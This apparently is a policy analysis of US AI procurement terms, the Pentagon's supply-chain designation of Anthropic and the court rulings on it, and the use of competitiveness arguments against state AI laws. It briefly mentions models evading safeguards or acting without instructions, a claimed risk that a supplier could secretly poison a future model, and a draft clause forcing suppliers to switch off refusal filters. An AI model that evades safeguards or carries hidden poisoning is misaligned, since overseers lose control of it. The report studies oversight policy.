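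GAO recommends that the CDAO address its staffing needs and specify the council's roles and how often it must meet. It also suggests that Congress consider requiring the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations. A statutory requirement would help because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

### A civilian ban on refusals

Civilian agencies came close to a similar rule. The General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), for all AI purchases that agencies made through GSA. The clause gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

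The draft also specified that suppliers did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Refusals can come from a model's training or from separate filters that block a request before the model answers. A supplier would probably have had to switch off the filters for government users. It could have left trained refusals in place, but any refusal would still have broken the draft's rule against them, a contradiction the draft did not resolve.

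The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, concluded that companies would have to disable their guardrails whenever those guardrails blocked a government request. It also argued that "lawful" is a weak limit when the government interprets the law loosely, particularly on surveillance.

The same draft contained several useful safeguards. It would have required suppliers to give agencies the means to oversee a system and intervene, including a summary of the steps between a question and its answer. Suppliers would also have had to report security incidents within 72 hours and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. Before retiring a model, they would have had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies at least 30 days to evaluate its successor alongside it, or at least 15 days if the new version was a minor one. The draft would have removed some safeguards and moved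 others from the supplier to the buyer. That could be reasonable for an agency with capable testers, but an agency without them would be worse off.

Large suppliers might have escaped the ban anyway, because the agency and the supplier could agree to rewrite several paragraphs of the clause in an individual order, including the one on refusals. The law firm Bradley (2026) advised contractors to prepare their objections before accepting the terms, because they would probably lose the chance afterwards.

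GSA dropped the ban in its second draft, on 17 June, as the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The draft also limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) links the changes to "substantial pushback from industry". Civil-liberties groups had also objected to the ban, so suppliers' bargaining power may not be the whole explanation.

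| Term | Draft of March 2026 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals under a supplier's own policies | Prohibited | GSA dropped the ban in June |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | The June draft limited it to the contract's purposes |
| Foreign AI systems | Prohibited | The June draft asked suppliers to maximise use of US models |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Within seven days | Still in the final clause |
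| Tests by the government | At any time, on its own benchmarks | The final clause keeps the right to run automated tests |
| Right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time, under the final clause |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Supplier pays, with no cap | The final clause caps it at 25% of the order |

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Officials could use the clause immediately, and it has been mandatory for new contracts since 19 October 2026. GSA can still rescind it, and a formal rule will need another round of public comment.

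The clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy. Now that the ban on refusals is gone, an ordinary usage policy should conflict with much less of the clause.

The combination of notice and suspension may be the most valuable part. A supplier that materially weakens a model's guardrails must tell the agency within seven days, and the agency can then stop using the model without proving that anything has gone wrong. The protection is incomplete because much depends on what the supplier considers "material", and an agency could unknowingly use a less safe model for up to a week.

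### Ideological neutrality

Another dispute over the civilian clause concerned politics. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. GSA's drafts repeated these "unbiased AI principles", but the final clause mostly replaces them with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman responded to the change with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will 2026).

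The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that people could understand "ideological content" very differently and that the phrase could become a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, thought the final version was much less harmful but left officials some room to put political pressure on suppliers.

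The Pentagon went further on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo from John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, that makes compliance with the neutrality rules mandatory. Tenaglia supplied three templates, which officials may adapt to the risk of each purchase. One helps officials choose what a supplier must disclose, one lists the documents bidders must submit, and one provides contract wording.

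The part of this that favors admitting uncertainty is a real safeguard, because an intelligence summary that hides gaps in the evidence could get people killed. Admitting uncertainty also makes a model more neutral. Testing for ideology is much harder because people disagree about which answers are ideological.

The guidance also shows how much the Pentagon can demand when it wants to. Tenaglia's templates would work equally well for error rates on military tasks or tests of whether attackers can hijack an agent. The department has already accepted extra paperwork to check for political bias, so slowness cannot be a decisive objection to adding these checks.

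### Buying power used for safety

White House budget office rules already require some safety work. Memo M-25-21, from April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. High-impact uses include decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22 covers purchasing, and Bradley reads it as telling all agencies to adopt requirements similar to GSA's. A third memo, from December 2025, added documentation and disclosure requirements for suppliers as part of the neutrality policy. Neither April memo covers national security systems, which include some of the uses where failure could be most dangerous.

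A bill in the Senate would fill part of that gap. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding them to be material. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their information was still accurate.

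The bill would give the Pentagon more information but no new power to halt a system, and its security guidance would be voluntary. Which contracts it covers would depend on how officials value them. The four agreements of 2025, worth up to $200 million each, would be large enough to be covered if officials count potential award value, but some might not be if they count only obligated funds.

Banks defends the bill on competitive grounds. Vincent quotes him as saying it would help "maintain America's critical AI advantage" because rivals are trying to steal American technology. The argument is sound, since a lead over China is worth less if China can copy the model. In this case, the fear of a rival supports a stronger safeguard.

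Some American states have bought AI without insisting on such terms. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah for the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). Of the provisions, 77% were standard boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These percentages slightly overstate the problem, because a contract with 100 provisions may need only one good clause on audits. But some contracts last a decade or more, so an agency that forgets to ask for an audit right may have to wait a long time to ask again.

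Kim and Kesari recommend standard clauses on responsible AI, closer review for riskier systems, and a fact sheet from every supplier before it wins or renews a contract. Standard clauses would help even an agency in a hurry, because its staff would not have to draft safety terms from scratch.

### When a buyer has enough leverage

A government can set safety terms when refusing them would cost the supplier more than accepting them. The cost of the particular term matters at least as much as the government's share of the supplier's sales.

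Suppose a lab has $70 billion in yearly revenue, including $200 million from a government contract. At a hypothetical profit margin of 30%, the contract earns the lab $60 million a year, so the lab should be willing to spend $1 million on extra test reports to keep it. But suppose the government instead demanded a change to the lab's main model that drove away customers who provide 0.5% of its other revenue. The lab would lose about $350 million in sales and $105 million in profit, which is more than the contract earns, so it would do better to give up the contract.

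A buyer with a tiny share of the market can still get reports, test access and a right to stop using the product. These terms place little burden on the supplier, and a large lab already produces much of the material for its own purposes. GSA's revisions fit this pattern. The terms GSA kept mostly give the government information or control over its own use, and it dropped the bans on refusals and foreign components. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the June draft, including to its treatment of open-source AI. The final version exempted fully open models from some of the foreign-control requirements.

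Purchasing law also favours modest terms. JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* points out that federal officials need a waiver before they add conditions inconsistent with customary practice to a commercial purchase. A condition therefore becomes easier to impose once other large customers ask for it.

A government has the most leverage over suppliers before it awards a contract, while several are still competing. The Pentagon's 30-day rule weakens that leverage, because a buyer committed to deploying the newest models quickly cannot easily threaten to wait. Modular systems strengthen it by letting the government credibly threaten to switch suppliers.

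The Pentagon can also put pressure on AI labs in ways that ordinary customers can't. It removed Anthropic from its supply chain, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that a court decision backing the removal could make other contractors more cautious about publicising disputes. If the Pentagon can press a frontier lab this hard to loosen its limits, it can also get a test report from one.

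The buyer may not have the staff to use the report. A right to run tests is little use to an office with seven of its ten posts empty, and suppliers will soon learn which customers never check. At the Pentagon, a shortage of qualified staff now limits safety terms more than any shortage of bargaining power does.

Small buyers face the opposite problem. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a small contractor that is responsible to the government for its AI provider's conduct, but uses the provider's model under a standard online agreement it cannot negotiate. If the government imposes a safety term on such a firm, the firm may sign it without any change to the model. The remedy is to place the duty on the lab or to combine many small orders into a large one. American states already combine orders for other goods through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract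 that the rest can adopt. Kim and Kesari warn that this can also lock many governments into the same bad terms, so the state that negotiates first needs the best lawyers and testers.

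## What happened when a supplier kept its own limits

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use its Claude models. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The fullest public account of the dispute is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the August ruling in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Anthropic. The government did not dispute most of the facts in the ruling.

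### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack targets without human intervention.

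These limits were weaker safeguards than the later dispute might suggest. They existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, so they worked only if the Pentagon honored the contract.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth extended to every AI supplier in his January memo. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

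Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who is also responsible for the Barrier Removal Board. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It argued that Congress had written existing surveillance law before AI changed what was possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The company also objected on moral grounds, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

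The Pentagon's best evidence that the limits were unworkable is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer under missile attack cannot wait for a company to respond. The two sides could have solved this by agreeing on the exceptions in advance, and they were still exchanging draft wording in March.

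### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he warned, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The designation would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, which is inconsistent with forcing Anthropic to supply it.

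Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that current technology could not handle some uses safely and reliably.

Trump announced the government's response on social media the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

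Agencies with no part in the dispute complied within days. GSA removed Claude from the USAi platform, and the housing finance regulator stopped using it. State Department staff received internal messages to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". His judgement deserves little weight, because he was a competitor writing on the night his company lost a customer. OpenAI later amended the agreement.

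If the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic, it objected more to the company than to the limits. If not, the ban moved the work to a lab with weaker limits in less than a day. Either way, Anthropic's refusal could not keep frontier AI out of the two uses it objected to, because another lab was ready to replace it.

### What the label does to other companies

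A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Congress allowed this because it was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and a warning would help a saboteur more than an honest firm. Hegseth relied on two laws, and as the law firm Jones Walker explains, legal challenges under each go to a different court.

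| | 2011 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

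Under the 2011 law, Anthropic could not supply products for national security systems as a contractor or a subcontractor. These systems include equipment for intelligence, military command and weapons. A company building targeting software would have had to remove Claude from it. The law did not stop the same company from using Claude to write job advertisements, but Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that ban.

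Contractors have reason to go further than the law requires, because the Pentagon can quietly decline to hire them again. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

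This effect on third parties gave the government far more leverage than its own purchases did. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.1% of the annual revenue rate that Anthropic reached in October, and a lab can give up a contract that small. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the whole agreement.

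Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit. The full measures lasted less than a month before Judge Lin suspended them on 26 March. Anthropic's revenue then grew quickly, which the government cited as evidence that the label had not harmed the company's reputation. Lin replied that growth after her order was weak evidence of what would have happened without it. She was right about the broadest measures, but the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout and evidently did not cripple the company.

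### Two courts

In her final ruling, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the 2011 law is about covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary.

The Pentagon's technical case had largely failed by then. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. Government lawyers dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

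Michael's conduct also counted against the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth made it formal, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was running the negotiations, wrote it himself. Lin found no sign that officials had seriously considered anything milder than exclusion. She left the Pentagon free to end its contract with Anthropic in the ordinary way and buy from someone else.

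The D.C. Circuit, which reviewed only the designation under the 2018 law, declined in April to suspend that designation. The Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military AI during a war. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, 2026).

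In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the panel's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use an old version for ever. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

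The majority had good grounds for some of this. Congress used broader language in 2018 than in 2011, and judges may have to uphold a policy even if they think it is foolish. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2011 definition.

The court's reading of "manipulate" is harder to limit to Anthropic. Every frontier lab shapes its models through training, so any lab that also enforces limits the Pentagon dislikes could meet the definition. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in dissent, writing that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, draws the same conclusion in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

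The need for speed also influenced the judgment. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude, because doing so would bring "delay, expense, and uncertainty". But the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove the product, and it could have reviewed which uses were dangerous during that time.

At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Keeping a person in charge of the weapon reduces the problem. Replacing the supplier does not remove it, because other models are unpredictable too.

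On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties filed a supporting brief a week later. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force for now.

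### The agency that wanted to keep Claude

In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. The deadline was 180 days after the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal. Companies that did not comply would risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month, the contractors heard that they could disregard the instruction for now.

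*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) describes resistance to the ban inside the government. Senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and helps protect military networks, argued that losing Anthropic's Mythos model would make it far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. Officials were also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that stopping this work would have been "unilateral disarmament". The NSA kept its access throughout, despite the ban.

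"Unilateral disarmament" is a phrase from the race-to-deploy argument, but here it was used to argue for keeping a supplier that the Pentagon had expelled for having too many safeguards. If falling behind China is the greatest danger, banning a leading American lab is a strange response. Former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta and others made a similar case to the D.C. Circuit, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

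Pentagon officials reply that the ban has not slowed them down. One said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Both accounts could be correct. A ban on everything a company makes removes models that are easy to replace, such as one that summarises reports, along with models that are not, such as one that finds software flaws its competitors miss.

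The Pentagon has not changed its formal position. In early September, after Lin's ruling, Michael wrote that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

### Who should decide

The government's principle is sound. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the chief executive of an AI company. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden missions, unelected executives would be setting the country's military policy.

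But a supplier that declines to sell something does not control the customer. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". As long as that is true, a refusal may delay the government and cost it some money, but the government still makes its own decisions. If a company believes its product will fail at a task and that people may die as a result, it should be free to refuse the work, as an engineer may refuse to certify a bridge.

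The government's position is stronger when no other supplier can meet its needs. If Mythos has no equal, Anthropic's terms for it could work almost like national policy, and the public would have reason to object even if the terms were wise. In a democracy, Congress should decide. It could authorise the disputed uses, prohibit them, or require a supplier to provide a model for defined purposes, with compensation. The phrase "all lawful uses" does not settle the question of surveillance if Congress never considered what AI makes possible. The 17 former officials point out that the Pentagon has not explained why it should be able to conduct domestic mass surveillance.

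Neither principle justifies what the government did on 27 February. The Pentagon could have upheld its own principle by ending the contract, which Amodei had offered to help with. The ban on military contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic did not give elected officials control of military operations, and served mainly to warn other suppliers.

### The effect on other suppliers

Some people in the industry took the measures as a warning. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies said the measures could discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete directly with Anthropic, supported it before the D.C. Circuit. However, these statements express worries and were made to influence a court.

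Evidence that any lab weakened a safeguard because of Anthropic's punishment is much harder to find, partly because outsiders can't see when a lab quietly decides not to propose a limit. The eight companies that accepted "lawful operational use" in May could have been reacting to the punishment. But Hegseth had said in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so at least some of them might have signed anyway.

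Anthropic's own behaviour is better documented, and it suggests that ordinary bargaining can loosen safeguards more than threats do. The company gave up most of its restrictions during polite negotiations, before anyone threatened it. After the ultimatum it kept the remaining two, and Vincent described the two sides as still at an impasse in October. But Anthropic may have cared most about those two, in which case no form of pressure would have worked.

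The dispute also provides little evidence about whether the limits made anyone safer. Lin's ruling describes no operation that either limit stopped. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, but he identified no attempt to halt it, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object. The limits may therefore have barely hindered the military, and they may also have prevented very little so far, since nobody outside the government knows whether it would have used Claude in either forbidden way.

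Anthropic is also an unusual supplier. It had tens of billions of dollars in revenue from private customers, a public reputation for caution and enough money to litigate in two courts at once. A small targeting-software company whose main customer was the Pentagon would have had far more reason to sign by five o'clock.

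## How national competitiveness is used against regulation

Anthropic's two limits existed only in a contract, and a single customer could punish the company for keeping them. A legal duty is harder to bargain away because it binds every lab. Opponents of such duties often use competitiveness framing, in which they present an AI rule mainly as harmful to the nation's standing against its rivals. This is the usual form of the race-to-deploy argument against regulation, and it combines several claims that need separate evidence.

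### What opponents of a rule would have to show

The most common claim is that compliance slows developers down. Good evidence would be the number of weeks a rule adds to a model's release. Compliance spending is a poor measure of delay, because a lab with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can hire compliance staff without taking anyone away from training models. Requiring companies to publish a safety plan should add almost no time for the 12 that published or updated one in 2025. If qualified auditors are scarce, however, requiring an outside auditor's approval before each release could add months.

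Opponents also claim that differing state laws multiply compliance costs. President Trump wrote in the 2025 executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The added cost depends on how the laws differ. California requires labs to report a serious incident within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, so a lab that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines at little more than the cost of meeting New York's. Costs multiply when laws contradict each other or require separate tests of the same model. Even then, the sensible remedy is one national rule rather than no rule.

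When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, it warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. But a state can regulate companies that do business there wherever their offices are, so a lab would have to give up its Californian customers to escape the law. The threat to withhold a product is more plausible. Meta kept some of its models out of the European Union in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. A small country has more reason to worry about this than California does, because a lab loses less by staying out of a smaller market.

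Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt made the claim about rivals bluntly in 2021 when he said, "China's not busy stopping things because of regulation." But China does regulate AI, and since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Much of this is political censorship, which may do little to prevent a catastrophe but still takes developers' time. A fair comparison would measure how long each country's rules delay similar models. Schmidt has since rejected the hands-off approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote.

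The last claim is that a national champion, a dominant domestic company that the state leaves largely alone, protects democracy. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal quote a 2024 article by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who describes a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, with "no third option." They point out that the article implicitly presents companies like OpenAI as defenders of democracy. Supporters of this view would have to show that lightly regulated, dominant companies innovate faster than a regulated, competitive industry, and that they would use their lead in the country's interest.

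### Dominance as federal policy

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed the first order on AI leadership of his second term, which makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He told officials to review everything the government had done under President Biden's 2023 AI order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of this policy. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump's order gives no example of a model that this requirement had delayed.

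The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI. M-25-21, which replaced the first memo, still requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, so officials who had been told to remove obstacles evidently did not consider this test an obstacle.

Companies helped to link state AI laws to competition with China. In a March 2025 submission to the White House for a planned AI strategy, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It argued that China could benefit if American labs had to comply with burdensome state rules. This argument would need evidence both that the patchwork of state laws burdens American labs and that the burden helps their Chinese rivals.

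A few months later, Trump's allies in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* explains that the moratorium was part of a large budget bill and would have tied states' broadband money to compliance. Campaigners for states' rights, AI safety and children's safety objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium offered no federal safety rules in return, so the patchwork claim could not have justified it even if true.

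The strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, followed in July. Trump promised at its launch to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, according to TIME. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) is less one-sided than these slogans. It tells agencies that fund AI projects to consider a state's "regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* describes this as a lever against state regulation. The plan also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that are not unduly restrictive, which leaves officials wide discretion to decide which laws are prudent.

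Other parts of the plan undermine the idea that safeguards are the main obstacle. The plan says that the bottleneck is slow adoption rather than a shortage of models, and that the causes include distrust, complex regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". It also acknowledges that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, and recommends research on understanding and controlling them, and guidelines to help agencies run their own tests.

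The plan also directed the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to keep comparing AI adoption by American and rival security agencies. Advocates of the race-to-deploy argument usually assume its first premise, and these comparisons would supply evidence for it.

### The order against state laws

Trump targeted state AI laws again in December 2025. The order quoted above gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court, and gave the commerce secretary 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list could lose some of their remaining federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.

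A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade judges to strike it down, and overriding state laws more generally requires an act of Congress. In the meantime, lawsuits and the threat of losing federal money can discourage a legislature from regulating AI even if it has done nothing unlawful, especially in a poor state.

The order offers little evidence for its claim that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win "a race with adversaries for supremacy." It doesn't estimate how much any law has slowed any company. Two of its three objections to state laws have little to do with speed. One is that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers, and the other is that some states regulate beyond their borders. These may be good objections, but they don't depend on competition with other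 countries.

The number of state laws is also a poor measure of how much regulation slows frontier development. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) lists algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and transparency among the subjects of recent state laws. A rule on deepfakes in election advertisements may burden a campaign without delaying model training.

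Trump asked his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules but exempt lawful state rules on child safety, most data centre infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. Because of the last exemption, California could lose its power to regulate a lab under such a law and still refuse to buy the lab's model unless it was audited.

### The states legislated anyway

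California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models despite this pressure. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, describes all three laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the Illinois law.

| Law | Takes effect | Some of its main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
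| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's governor signed SB 53 two months after the Action Plan. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's December order, and Illinois enacted the strictest of the three laws in July 2026. New York had opened registration for developers by November. If the federal campaign was meant to stop states from legislating on frontier AI, it failed in the states where it arguably mattered most.

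The competitiveness argument may have done more to weaken state AI laws than to stop them. California's SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which would have required developers to undergo audits and be able to shut a model down. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that maximum down to $1 million, which a company with Anthropic's revenue takes in about every seven minutes.

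It is hard to tell how much of this was due to competitiveness framing. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was to its design, which he said judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. Companies also lobby against rules that cost them money even when no foreign rival is involved. Earlier drafts and private correspondence would be the best evidence of whether fear of China changed a particular clause, but the public has seen little of either.

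One of the December order's main objections to state AI laws fits these three poorly. Trump wrote that the patchwork is hardest on start-ups, but New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's heaviest duties have the same threshold. Most companies that large can afford to write a safety plan.

### Europe's delay

The European Union's experience fits the framing better, at first sight. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying these duties until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

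Another reason for delay, besides competitiveness, was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. A firm that must meet a requirement before anyone has defined it may spend heavily on the wrong work, so a short delay would have made sense even without competition from America and China.

The proposal also left in place the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, so it mainly benefited companies that build or use AI for hiring, lending, medicine and similar work. It could speed up adoption, but it leaves people less protected from faulty systems in the meantime. The proposal is weak evidence that Europe gave up safeguards on frontier models to keep pace with a rival.

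### Washington's turn in 2026

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their frontier models before release. It also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* calls this "a sharp change" from an approach that had put beating China ahead of safeguards.

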